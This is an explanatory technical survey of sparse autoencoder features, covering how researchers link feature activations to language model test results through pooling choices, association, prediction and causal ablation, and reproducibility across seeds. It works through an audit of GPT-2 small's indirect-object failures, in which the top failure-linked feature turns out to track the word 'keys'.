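# Linking language model behaviour to internal activity with sparse autoencoder features

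## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and how it is joined to a test result

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It turns each vector of activity, hundreds or thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning, into a short list of active units from a much larger set. Researchers call these units features, and many respond to something a person can name, such as a topic or a turn of phrase.

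Behavioural tests record whether the model answered correctly, refused a request or produced a harmful reply, but not the computation behind the result. Researchers therefore match feature activity to the test result for each prompt and look for features whose activity correlates with the outcome. They might use such a feature to flag likely errors or to identify a part of the computation worth altering. The correlation might also be an accident of the prompts they used or the particular SAE they trained.

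### The residual stream and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that carry one vector per token from the first layer to the last. Each layer computes an output from these vectors and adds it to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's embedding (the vector the token starts with) and the output of every layer so far. All communication between layers goes through the residual stream, so it is a natural place to record.

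In GPT-2 small, an old model of 124 million parameters that interpretability researchers still use heavily, the residual stream has 768 dimensions. There is no reason to expect any single dimension to mean anything, because rotating every matrix that touches the residual stream changes all the coordinates but leaves the model's behaviour exactly the same. Neurons, the units inside a layer that apply a non-linear function to their input, are more likely to be individually meaningful because the non-linearity singles out their axes. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context.

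The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied in very small networks. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore represent far more properties than it has dimensions if each property has its own direction and the directions can overlap slightly. For example, five directions in a plane can be spaced like the corners of a pentagon. If one is active at strength 1, a measurement along either neighbour gives a false signal of about 0.31. The two directions on the far side give about −0.81, which a ReLU (a function that sets negative numbers to zero) removes. The remaining 0.31 is interference, which does little harm as long as the properties are rare, because two of them seldom occur together.

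This has been demonstrated in toy models but remains a hypothesis about large ones, and Elhage and colleagues say they do not know how much carries over. SAEs are still based on this hypothesis. If a residual vector is the sum of a few directions from a very large set, it should be possible to learn that set.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let $x$ be a residual-stream vector with $n$ entries, and let the SAE have $M$ features, with $M$ much larger than $n$. In the notation of Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, the encoder computes the feature activations and the decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

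$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

Here $d_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. A feature consists of an activation $f_i$, which is zero on most tokens and positive on a few, and a decoder direction $d_i$, the vector it adds to the reconstruction when active. Together, the features form the SAE's dictionary. A widely used public SAE for GPT-2 small has 24,576 features, 32 for every dimension of the residual stream. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4 activations in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024).

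Training minimises a loss with two terms, averaged over activations from a large body of text:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)).$$

The squared error penalises inaccurate reconstruction, $S$ grows as the activations become less sparse, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of $S$ relative to the error. The loss contains no term for concepts. After training, a person or another language model reads passages on which a feature is active and proposes a label, such as "legal citations". The label is a guess about what the feature tracks, and the feature may match it only loosely or only in some contexts.

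SAE variants differ mainly in the function $\sigma$ and the penalty $S$. Suppose four features have pre-activations (the encoder's values before $\sigma$ is applied) of 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.8.

In the original method, $\sigma$ is a ReLU and $S$ is the L1 norm, the sum of the activations. The ReLU passes 3.0, 1.2 and 0.4. During training, the L1 penalty pushes small activations towards zero, but it also reduces large ones. For a single feature with a unit-length direction and true strength $a$, the loss $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$ has its minimum at $f = a - \lambda/2$, so the activation is too weak by a constant amount, an effect called shrinkage. Training can also lower the penalty without switching off any feature, by scaling the encoder down and the decoder up. The standard fix is to hold every decoder direction at length one.

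Gao and colleagues use TopK instead. The encoder keeps the $k$ largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero, so with $k = 1$ only the 3.0 remains. This sets the sparsity exactly, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty. It also makes individual features harder to interpret, because whether one feature counts as active depends on how strongly the others respond to the same token. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, trained their SAE with TopK at $k = 64$. When they used the features to classify text, they replaced TopK with a fixed threshold, chosen so that 64 features per token were still active on average.

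JumpReLU builds in the threshold from the start, giving each feature its own threshold $\theta_i$. The function leaves values above $\theta_i$ unchanged and sets the rest to zero. With a threshold of 0.5, the 3.0 and the 1.2 stay as they are. The penalty is the L0 norm, which counts active features. In the one-feature case above, the best activation is now exactly $a$ if $a^2 > \lambda$ and zero otherwise, with no shrinkage. A tiny shift in a threshold changes nothing for almost every input, so ordinary gradient descent gets a zero gradient and can't adjust the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead use a substitute derivative that is non-zero only in a narrow window around the threshold.

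None of these variants rebuilds $x$ perfectly. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction recovers. A high share doesn't guarantee that the missing part is unimportant. Gao and colleagues note that an SAE with some reconstruction error may miss the features that matter for behaviour. Any analysis built on the SAE's features leaves out whatever the reconstruction missed.

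### Building the join

A join consists of a table that pairs each test item's behavioural outcome with the feature activations recorded on that item, and the claim someone draws from it. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a join for multiple-choice questions in enough detail to follow from start to finish.

The researcher first runs the test and scores each item. A score can be a bare pass or fail: Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, an audit of GPT-2 small's failures, count a trial as a success only if the model's answer matches the expected name exactly. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also keep a graded score. A language model assigns every candidate next token a number, its logit, and they take the margin

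$$m = z_{\text{correct}} - z_{\text{wrong}},$$

where $z_{\text{wrong}}$ is the logit of the strongest wrong option. A margin of −0.1 is a near miss and one of −6 is a confident error, a difference that pass or fail would hide. Refusals and harmful replies have no single correct token, so a person or a second model has to label them, and any labelling mistakes go into the table along with everything else.

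The next step is to choose which layer to record. It must have a trained SAE, because an SAE trained on one layer's activations may not fit another's. Gao and colleagues chose a layer towards the end of the network (three-quarters of the way up in GPT-2 small) because they expected it to hold many features without yet being specialised for predicting the next token.

The choice of tokens matters at least as much. Nourbakhsh and colleagues record at six places: the final token of the prompt, the question, the block of answer options, the reasoning the model generates, the text of the correct option and the text of the strongest wrong option. Locating the correct option requires the answer key, so features recorded there can help diagnose an error afterwards but could not warn of one in use. Features recorded during the generated reasoning may also come too late, because the model's answer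 may already be fixed by then and an active feature may reflect the mistake instead of preceding it.

The researcher then runs the SAE's encoder on every recorded vector. For an item with 20 recorded tokens and an SAE with 24,576 features, this gives a grid of 20 by 24,576 activations, nearly all of them zero. The test result applies to the whole item, so the researcher reduces each column of the grid to one number, a step called pooling. The resulting table has one row per test item, one column per feature and a column for the score.

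### How pooling changes the answer

Several pooling rules are in common use. *Last-token* pooling keeps only the activation on the final token. *Follow the Features* (2026), a study of how to select training data with SAE features, uses this rule because tokens in this kind of model have no access to later tokens, so only the final token's vector can draw on the entire sequence. Mean pooling averages the activations over tokens, and maximum pooling takes the highest one. According to *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the mean dilutes a signal that appears on only a few tokens, while the maximum preserves it but is more sensitive to outliers. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead sums the activations, and in one version replaces the sum with 1 if it exceeds 1 and with 0 otherwise.

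For example, a feature might have activations of 0, 4 and 0.5 on the three tokens of prompt A, and 2, 2 and 2 on the three tokens of prompt B.

| Pooling rule | Prompt A | Prompt B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 4 | 2 | A |
| Mean | 1.5 | 2 | B |
| Sum | 4.5 | 6 | B |
| Last token | 0.5 | 2 | B |
| Sum, cut at 1 | 1 | 1 | neither |

Suppose the model failed on A and passed on B. The feature is more active on the failure if we use the maximum, but more active on the success if we use the mean, even though the model, the SAE and the prompts are the same. Both rules are valid, but the maximum measures whether the feature became strongly active anywhere, while the mean measures how active it was throughout.

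Prompt length can also affect the result through the rule used to combine a feature's token activations into one value per prompt. A sum grows with the number of tokens, and a maximum tends to grow too, since a longer prompt gives the feature more chances to reach a high value. If the failed prompts happen to be longer, a feature may appear linked to failure only because of length. Trying every rule and keeping the one that gives the most striking result is a form of selection, so the items used to make that choice cannot also serve as a fair test of it.

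### Three strengths of claim

A finished table can support claims of different strength. The weakest claim is association, which means that the feature's activation differs between items with different outcomes. A stronger claim is that the activation predicts the outcome on new items better than chance. The strongest is that the feature causally influences the outcome, so that changing the feature changes the outcome.

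*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) classifies interpretability claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of association, intervention and counterfactual. Prediction counts as association because it does not involve changing the model. When joining features to test results, it is still useful to distinguish prediction from association in the data already examined, because a link can look convincing on the items used to find it and fail on new ones.

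Showing that a feature is associated with a test result requires items with each outcome, a measured difference in the feature's activation between the two groups, and a correction for the number of features examined. The correction is essential because, if 24,576 features are tested at the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 1,200 will pass even if none is related to the outcome. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) raises the same concern about spurious correlations in high-dimensional activations generally. A genuine association can also be indirect. If a model is bad at chemistry, a feature that tracks chemistry will be more active on the model's errors, even if it plays no part in causing them.

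Predictions must be tested on items that played no part in choosing the features, the pooling rule or the weights of the classifier that turns activations into a forecast. A common score is the AUROC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random failure above a random success; 0.5 is guessing. It is easy to overlook leaks between the training and test items. Nourbakhsh and colleagues present each question under three prompt templates and several orderings of the answers, so a random split of the prompts would put versions of the same question on both sides. To avoid this, they split the original questions, using roughly 60 per cent for discovery, 20 for validation and 20 for the final test. Predicting results on another dataset is a harder test than predicting them on new items from the same source.

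A good prediction may be all that a monitoring system needs, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the information behind it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) treats this as a main limitation of any method that trains a classifier on activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how such information may be left over from earlier processing and not used in any later computation.

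To show causal influence, researchers have to edit the activations and run the model again. Let $r$ be the residual vector at some token, $a$ the feature's activation there and $d$ its decoder direction. Nourbakhsh and colleagues replace $r$ with

$$r' = r + (\tau - a)\,d ,$$

which moves the feature's activation to a target value $\tau$, at least nominally, and leaves the rest of the vector alone, including the part the SAE failed to reconstruct. With $\tau = 0$ the edit removes the feature's contribution, which is ablation. With $\tau$ above $a$ it adds a multiple of the decoder direction, which is steering. The researcher then compares the score with that of an unedited run on the same prompt.

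That comparison is not enough by itself, because a large change to a model's internal activity in almost any direction may disturb its output. Researchers also need to make the same edit to other features as a control. Nourbakhsh and colleagues choose their control features at random from those active on the test items. It also matters what counts as a change in output, because an edit can shift the margin between two answers without altering which one the model gives.

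Joshi and colleagues use refusal to illustrate which claims each kind of evidence supports. A correlation between a layer's activations and refusal supports the claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If editing those activations changes the refusal rate, we can conclude that the edit has this effect under the conditions tested. That result doesn't show that the edited part is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals).

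Causal influence is the strongest of the three claims, but it does not imply the other two. Steering along a feature's direction may change the model's answers on prompts where the feature is normally inactive, even though the feature's activity does not help predict those answers. A feature can also be more active when the model makes errors, and so help predict them, while its decoder direction has little effect on whether the model chooses the right or wrong answer.

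### What can change when someone repeats a join

Any of these claims may fail when another researcher, or the same one a month later, repeats the work. Repeating the work can mean at least five different things.

| What varies | What the change affects | What can stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt seed | which test items the researcher samples | the model and the SAE |
| SAE seed | the SAE's starting weights, and so its dictionary | the model, the SAE's training data, the test items |
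| Model seed | the language model's own training run | the architecture, the training recipe, the test items |
| Model checkpoint | which saved state of the language model is under test | the training run, the test items, possibly the SAE |
| SAE checkpoint | which saved state of the SAE encodes the activations | the model, the SAE seed, the test items |

Papers often use "seed" without specifying which kind. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi use five prompt seeds, each of which generates a new set of test sentences for the same model and SAE. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, vary the SAE seed and hold everything else fixed, including the order of the training data. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, likewise keep the data and hyperparameters identical. Two abstracts that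 both report results "robust across seeds" may therefore describe unrelated findings.

The join between a feature and a test result depends on the prompts, the dictionary and the model, and repeating the analysis with only one of them changed tests only the effect of that change. Suppose a feature is the strongest correlate of failure under each of a hundred prompt seeds. All hundred runs used the same dictionary, so they don't show whether a newly trained SAE would contain the feature. Even a feature that appears in every SAE trained on the model may have correlated with failure in only one sample of prompts. Neither result shows whether the join would hold for a later checkpoint of the model, where the failure itself may have disappeared.

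For some repeats, the researcher must also identify the corresponding feature before checking whether the result is stable. A new prompt seed leaves the SAE unchanged, so feature 512 is still the same feature. With a new SAE seed, the numbering is arbitrary, and the researcher needs a matching rule to decide which feature of the new dictionary, if any, corresponds to the old one. Matching is harder still with a new model seed because, by the rotation argument of Elhage and colleagues, separately trained models have no shared residual stream coordinates, so their decoder directions cannot be compared directly as vectors.

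To compare features across model checkpoints, a researcher can either train a new SAE for the new checkpoint or reuse the old one. If she trains a new one, both the model and the SAE have changed, and either could explain a missing feature. Reusing the old SAE keeps the features' index numbers the same, but the SAE is then encoding activations it wasn't trained on. If a feature stops activating, the model's computation may have changed, or the old encoder may just no longer fit the model's activations.

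## Association: which features fire differently when the model fails

Association is the easiest of the three claims to establish. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested for it in GPT-2 small, using 300 prompts, a public SAE and about twenty minutes on a laptop. They found a feature that was 56 times as active on failures as on successes, then ran three checks that overturned most of their first explanation for it. Their audit is small enough that a reader can follow every number and use the published figures to work out where the result came from.

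### The task and its scoring

The task is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". It can be solved by listing the names so far, crossing out any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced GPT-2 small's version of this rule to 26 attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information from one token's position to another. Some heads detect the repeated name, and others turn attention away from it. A third group, the name movers, copies the remaining name to the end of the sentence. The three main name movers are in layers 9 and 10 of the model's twelve layers, which are numbered from 0 to 11.

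Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated 300 prompts from four sentence templates, 29 first names, eight places and eight objects. They let GPT-2 small continue each prompt with its most likely tokens and compared the first word with the expected name. The model got 239 prompts right (79.7 per cent) and 61 wrong.

They say this accuracy is within the range Wang and colleagues reported, but the two scores measure different things. Wang and colleagues found that the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of cases across 100,000 examples. The right name's average probability was only 49 per cent. The average logit gap of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one, so most of the remaining probability must go to other words.

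Under the audit's stricter score, the continuation "John gave the keys to the" counts as a failure even if the model strongly prefers Mary to John. Some of the 61 failures, perhaps most, may therefore be ordinary English continuations, which exact matching can't distinguish from confusion about who received the object.

### From activations to a ranked list

The audit uses the residual stream at the input to layer 8, shortly before the name movers act. Bloom (2024) released the SAE for this layer as one of twelve in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. This SAE recovers 92.57 per cent of the variance with about 65 active features per token. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features with automatically generated labels, covers the layer well, which was another reason to choose it.

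For each prompt, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi average each feature's activation over the last three tokens. Each token has 65 active features, so at most about 200 of the 24,576 features can be active across the three, and nearly every entry in the table is zero. The average also includes any feature that responds to the object word in a prompt that ends "gave the keys to", because the last three tokens are "the", "keys" and "to".

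They then compare the 61 failures with the 239 successes, one feature at a time. The size of the difference is Cohen's $d$, the gap between the two means in units of the pooled standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{fail}} - \bar a_{\text{succ}}}{s_p}, \qquad s_p^2 = \frac{(n_{\text{fail}}-1)\,s_{\text{fail}}^2 + (n_{\text{succ}}-1)\,s_{\text{succ}}^2}{n_{\text{fail}}+n_{\text{succ}}-2}.$$

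Here $\bar a$ is a group's mean activation, $s$ its standard deviation and $n$ its number of prompts. A positive $d$ means the feature is more active on failures, and by convention 0.8 is a large effect. Feature 17,491 has a mean activation of 10.285 on failures and 0.182 on successes. Its $d$ is 2.93, which implies a pooled standard deviation of about 3.45.

To judge whether a difference could be chance, they use Welch's $t$:

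$$t = \frac{\bar a_{\text{fail}} - \bar a_{\text{succ}}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{fail}}^2/n_{\text{fail}} + s_{\text{succ}}^2/n_{\text{succ}}}} .$$

Unlike the older $t$-test, this version doesn't assume that the two groups are equally spread out, which would be badly wrong for a feature that is inactive on nearly every success. Because $t$ grows with the number of prompts, even a trivial difference gets a large $t$ with enough of them. $d$ doesn't grow this way, but a large $d$ can be luck when there are very few prompts, so it helps to have both. Feature 17,491 has a $t$ of 11.4.

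Each $t$ gives a $p$-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the feature had nothing to do with failure. At a threshold of 0.05, the 24,576 tests would give about 1,229 false alarms if nothing differed at all. (The real number would be lower, because a feature that stays silent on all 300 prompts can't raise an alarm.)

The Holm correction deals with this by making the threshold depend on the number of tests. It sorts the $p$-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/24,576 (about two in a million), the second with 0.05/24,575, and so on. Once a value misses its threshold, that feature and all the later ones fail. The chance of any false alarm in the whole list is then at most 5 per cent. In this audit a feature needs a $t$ of roughly 5.3 to pass, compared with about 2 for a single uncorrected test. The Benjamini–Hochberg method would have let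 more features through, since it limits only the expected share of false alarms among accepted features. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi preferred the stricter rule because a person then tries to interpret the label of every feature that passes.

After the correction, 146 features remain significant. Of all 24,576 features, 105 have a $d$ beyond 0.8 in either direction, and about 96 per cent are within 0.2 of zero. So the model's internal activity differs when it fails, by more than chance can explain.

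### One word in the prompt

Two language models had labelled feature 17,491 for Neuronpedia, and both labels are about cryptographic keys. One of the eight objects is "the keys". When Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi split the prompts by object, they found this:

| Object in the prompt | Failed | Succeeded | Odds of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the keys" | 42 | 3 | 42/3 = 14 |
| any of the other seven | 19 | 236 | 19/236 ≈ 0.081 |

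The odds ratio divides one row's odds by the other's:

$$\frac{42/3}{19/236} = \frac{42 \times 236}{3 \times 19} = \frac{9912}{57} \approx 174 .$$

The failure rates are 93.3 and 7.5 per cent, a ratio of about 12.5. The odds ratio is much larger because almost no "keys" prompt succeeds. If the word and the failure were unrelated, the probability of a split at least this lopsided would be about $9 \times 10^{-33}$ by Fisher's exact test. The authors noticed the pattern during the analysis and hadn't planned to test for it, which would normally be a reason for caution, but the probability remains tiny even after allowing for the choice among eight objects. None of the other seven objects has a failure rate above 16.2 per cent.

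The authors first proposed that the household word "keys" activates a feature for cryptographic keys, which then interferes with the choice of name. The feature's label may have made this explanation seem more plausible than it should have. The tokens whose logits the feature's decoder direction raises most include "stroke", "chain", "caps" and "binding". The authors associate these with cryptography, but all four also complete a word that begins with "key": keystroke, keychain, keycaps and keybinding. The feature may track the word "key" in general, which would explain why it fires here without any confusion of meanings.

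The published means also show that, among prompts containing "keys", the strength of the feature is almost no help in predicting whether the model will fail. The feature is active on 42 failures and 3 successes, the same split as the "keys" prompts. Averaged over those prompts, its activation is about 14.9 on the failures and 14.5 on the successes.

We can replace the feature with a column computed from the prompt text alone, which is 1 if the prompt contains "keys" and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 42/61 ≈ 0.689 on failures and 3/239 ≈ 0.013 on successes, and its pooled standard deviation is 0.232, so its $d$ is 2.91. The leading feature has a $d$ of 2.93, so it separates failures from successes about as well as a text search for "keys" would.

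The word "keys" may therefore be a confounder. It makes the feature fire and is associated with failure, so the feature would be associated with failure even if it did nothing. But the same table would result if the word caused failure *through* the feature. Because the feature is on for every "keys" prompt and off for the rest, sorting these prompts cannot distinguish the two explanations, and an intervention is needed.

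### Removing the feature

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi reran the 45 "keys" prompts and ablated the feature at every token. Accuracy fell from 6.7 to 4.4 per cent, or from three correct answers to two. If the feature were responsible for the failures, accuracy should have risen towards the 92.5 per cent that the model reaches with other objects. Accuracy on the other 255 prompts didn't change, as expected, because the feature is inactive there and the edit subtracts almost nothing.

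This rules out the simplest causal explanation, that feature 17,491 at layer 8 causes the wrong answer. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi leave three other explanations open. The error may arise in an earlier layer, several features may cause it together, or the feature may only indicate that the prompt contained "keys" after the model has already gone wrong.

The second possibility deserves some weight because GPT-2 small is known to compensate on this task. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three main name movers, the logit gap between the names fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying. A small effect after removal doesn't prove that the removed part had no role. However, feature 17,491's mean activation on failed prompts exceeds that of the other nine features in the top ten combined (10.3 against 7.3). If all their decoder directions have the same length, ablating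 it removed more than those nine contribute together.

Exact matching may also have hidden a partial effect, which a graded score such as the margin in the multiple-choice audit would have shown.

The feature might even have a clear causal role that this test could not detect. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that respond to a single word and its variants, in a collection that includes the SAE release used here. Ablating these features significantly lowered the logit of the feature's own word in 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE family and layer. By analogy, removing a "keys" feature might make the model less likely to write "keys" without affecting which name it writes after "to".

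Their results also make it risky to generalise from a single ablation with a single SAE. In the LlamaScope family of SAEs, the word recovered to within twice its original rank among the model's predictions in 96 to 98 per cent of cases, while features from two other families were harder to replace.

### Ten features with the information of one

As a second check, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi compared the SAE features with the raw activations. They trained a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of failure from a weighted sum of its inputs, on each set of inputs. They scored it by five-fold cross-validation, splitting the prompts into five parts and testing on each part a classifier trained on the other four. The AUROC was 0.929 with the 768 numbers of the residual stream, 0.927 with the top 100 SAE features, and 0.933 with all 24,576 features. Scores varied between folds by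 around 0.02, so these three are equal for practical purposes. On this task, the SAE gives the signal a readable label but doesn't make failure easier to predict.

The smaller feature sets are more revealing. The top feature alone scores 0.839, the top five 0.838 and the top ten 0.837. The text search for "keys" would score

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{42}{61} + \tfrac{236}{239}\right) \approx 0.838,$$

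because for a yes-or-no signal the AUROC is the average of the share of failures it catches and the share of successes it leaves alone. The nine features after the first add nothing because all ten carry the same piece of information. Only with 20 features does the score begin to rise, to 0.872, and with 50 it reaches 0.920.

That rise may be slightly inflated. The ranking by $d$ seems to use all 300 prompts, including those on which each classifier was then tested, so the test labels influenced which features were selected. The raw activations scored just as well without any such selection.

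### New prompts, a new winner

For the third check, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated 300 new prompts under each of four more random seeds, for five runs including the original. The model failed on 75.0 to 93.3 per cent of the "keys" prompts, depending on the run, with an average of 85.2 per cent. Overall accuracy ranged from 79.7 to 85.7 per cent. The original run had both the lowest accuracy and the highest failure rate on "keys", so the main results come from the most extreme of the five runs, although the effect is large in all of them.

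Feature 17,491 came first only in the original run. Three other features took first place in the remaining four, and all of them had been in the original top five:

| Column in the table | $d$ in the original run | Mean on failures | Mean on successes | Runs in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 17,491 | 2.93 | 10.285 | 0.182 | 1 |
| Feature 7,536 | 2.90 | 0.757 | 0.011 | 2 |
| Feature 19,149 | 2.89 | 1.132 | 0.019 | 1 |
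| Feature 21,307 | 2.79 | 1.297 | 0.023 | 0 |
| Feature 10,960 | 2.78 | 0.686 | 0.011 | 1 |
| Text search for "keys" | 2.91 | 0.689 | 0.013 | not in the audit |

These reruns changed only the prompt seed, so they show that the ranking is unstable under new prompts but don't test whether it also changes with the SAE seed.

It is easy to see why first place changes hands. A feature that fires on every "keys" prompt at a steady strength, and on nothing else, will have a $d$ close to 2.91 however weakly it fires, because $d$ divides by the spread. Feature 7,536 is less than a tenth as active as feature 17,491 and nearly ties with it. What separates the two is small variation in how strongly each one fires from prompt to prompt, and a new set of names and places reshuffles that. With groups of 61 and 239, the standard error of a $d$ this large is roughly 0.19, while the gap between first and second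 place is 0.03. (Features that fire on the same prompts rise and fall together, so this is only a rough comparison.)

Several features can respond to the same word for different reasons. One might fire on the token "keys" itself, another on small objects that people carry, and a third on the "to" that follows, where the model has already gathered information about the object. Averaging over three tokens gives one number per feature, which hides where each feature fired. Analysing each token position separately might have distinguished these features, but the audit's table holds only the averages, so the activations would have to be recorded again.

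The set of features that fire on "keys" prompts varies much less across the five runs than the top-ranked feature does. If the audit had named the set, the runs would probably have agreed. Because it named only the top feature among several near-ties, a repeatable result looked unrepeatable. Anyone who had run only one seed would have reported whichever feature ranked first in that run, with equal confidence.

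### The prompts without "keys"

If most of the 146 significant features are significant because of one word, they should no longer be significant when the prompts containing that word are removed. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi repeated the analysis on the 255 prompts with other objects. Five features were significant after the Holm correction, and the largest $d$ was about 1.40.

Part of that fall comes from lost statistical power. With only 19 failures left, the audit's cautious rule for small groups raises the required $t$ from about 5.3 to about 6.9. But the number of features with $d$ beyond 0.8 also fell, from 105 to 31, and a smaller sample doesn't systematically shrink $d$. Some of those 31 are probably noise, since two or three prompts can greatly change a mean over 19. The remaining failures seem to leave some trace in the activations, but it is weak, and Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi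 found no clear pattern in it.

The confound may also affect features associated with success. Feature 10,036, labelled as granting or offering something, averages 2.75 on successes and 1.19 on failures, a $d$ of −1.01. The paper cites this as minor support for the known circuit, since a model that represents the act of giving should be better at naming the receiver. But the difference doesn't pass the correction once the "keys" prompts are removed. The feature may simply respond less to handing over keys than to handing over a gift.

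### Word confounds in other feature searches

The audit covers one task, one layer, one SAE and one very small model, so a single strange word could be a quirk of that setting. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, found the same kind of confound in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They studied features that other researchers had taken to represent reasoning because the features are more active on worked-out solutions than on other text. Worked-out solutions also contain more words like "wait", "but" and "let", so a feature that detects one of those words would pass the same test.

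They ranked features by Cohen's $d$ between the two kinds of text, using the maximum activation in each passage, and kept the top 100. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each feature into non-reasoning text. This activated 45 to 90 per cent of the features, depending on the combination. For each remaining feature, they had a language model write non-reasoning passages that activated it and paraphrase real reasoning until it stopped activating. No feature passed all their tests.

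Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting the tokens and classified each feature by whichever had the strongest effect, which makes a finding of word-sensitivity more likely. A feature can also respond to "wait" and still carry some information about reasoning. But their result does undermine the inference from a large $d$ to a label such as "reasoning feature", which was nearly made in the "keys" audit.

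They also propose why SAEs might be prone to this. Suppose every reasoning passage contains a cue of strength $a$ along one fixed direction, plus a richer signal of overall strength $b$ that varies from passage to passage and spreads over $N$ other directions. All the directions are perpendicular, and the SAE's dictionary contains every one of them. An L1 penalty with weight $\lambda$ subtracts $\lambda/2$ from each activation, as in the one-feature case, and sets any activation smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero.

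Take $a = b = 1$, $N = 100$ and $\lambda = 0.4$. The cue drops from 1 to 0.8. The richer signal is just as strong overall, but it amounts to only about 0.1 in each of its hundred directions, below the cut-off of 0.2, so most of it vanishes. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected share of its squared length that survives is at most

$$\frac{2\,\varphi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{N}}{2b},$$

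where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. Here $u = 2$ and the bound is about 5 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for the cue. The model is deliberately simple and leaves out how an SAE actually learns its dictionary, so it shows how the bias could arise and not how large it is in practice. Bloom did train the GPT-2 SAEs with an L1 penalty, though, and a single word like "keys" is just the sort of compact signal that would survive it.

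A similar test for the audit could swap words instead of inserting them. One could take the 255 prompts with other objects, change only the object to "the keys", and run both versions of each prompt through the model. The names, place and template would be the same in both versions, so any rise in failures would be due to the object phrase. Comparing the logits of the two names would show whether the model had picked the wrong person or had only started to write "the".

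## Prediction: whether features say more than raw activations

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi predicted GPT-2 small's failures on one simple task about equally well from the raw residual stream and from SAE features. Other researchers have since run the same comparison on larger models and many more datasets, and the raw activations usually gave better predictions.

A predictor that scores well on fresh items from the same source hasn't just memorised its training examples, but it may still rely on quirks of that source. Some predictors that pass this test easily fail on a new dataset that poses the same question with different material. A good score on the new dataset shows that the predictor has learned more than those quirks.

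### The linear probe as a baseline

A linear probe is a classifier that scores a residual-stream vector $x$ with a weighted sum:

$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b .$$

A higher score means that the property in question, such as a coming error, is more likely. Training on labelled examples sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. A feature-based predictor does the same with the activations of a chosen set $I$ of SAE features:

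$$s(x) = \sum_{i \in I} v_i\, f_i(x) + c .$$

The encoder computes every $f_i$ from $x$, so the features can't contain information that $x$ lacks, but they could make that information easier to use. Without the encoder's threshold, each $f_i$ would be a weighted sum of the entries of $x$, and the whole predictor would reduce to a linear probe. The threshold lets the predictor pick out patterns that no single weighted sum can.

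Features might also help when labels are scarce. The residual stream of Google's Gemma-2-9B model has 3,584 dimensions, so a linear probe trained on 20 labelled examples can separate the two classes perfectly in infinitely many ways, many of which will fail on new examples. An SAE has learned its directions from a large amount of unlabelled text, so labels are needed only to select a few of them.

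### The test on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested these hopes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball, whether a headline made the front page and whether a sentence is grammatical. Nearly all the tasks concern a property of the text, which is easier to define than a model's own mistakes.

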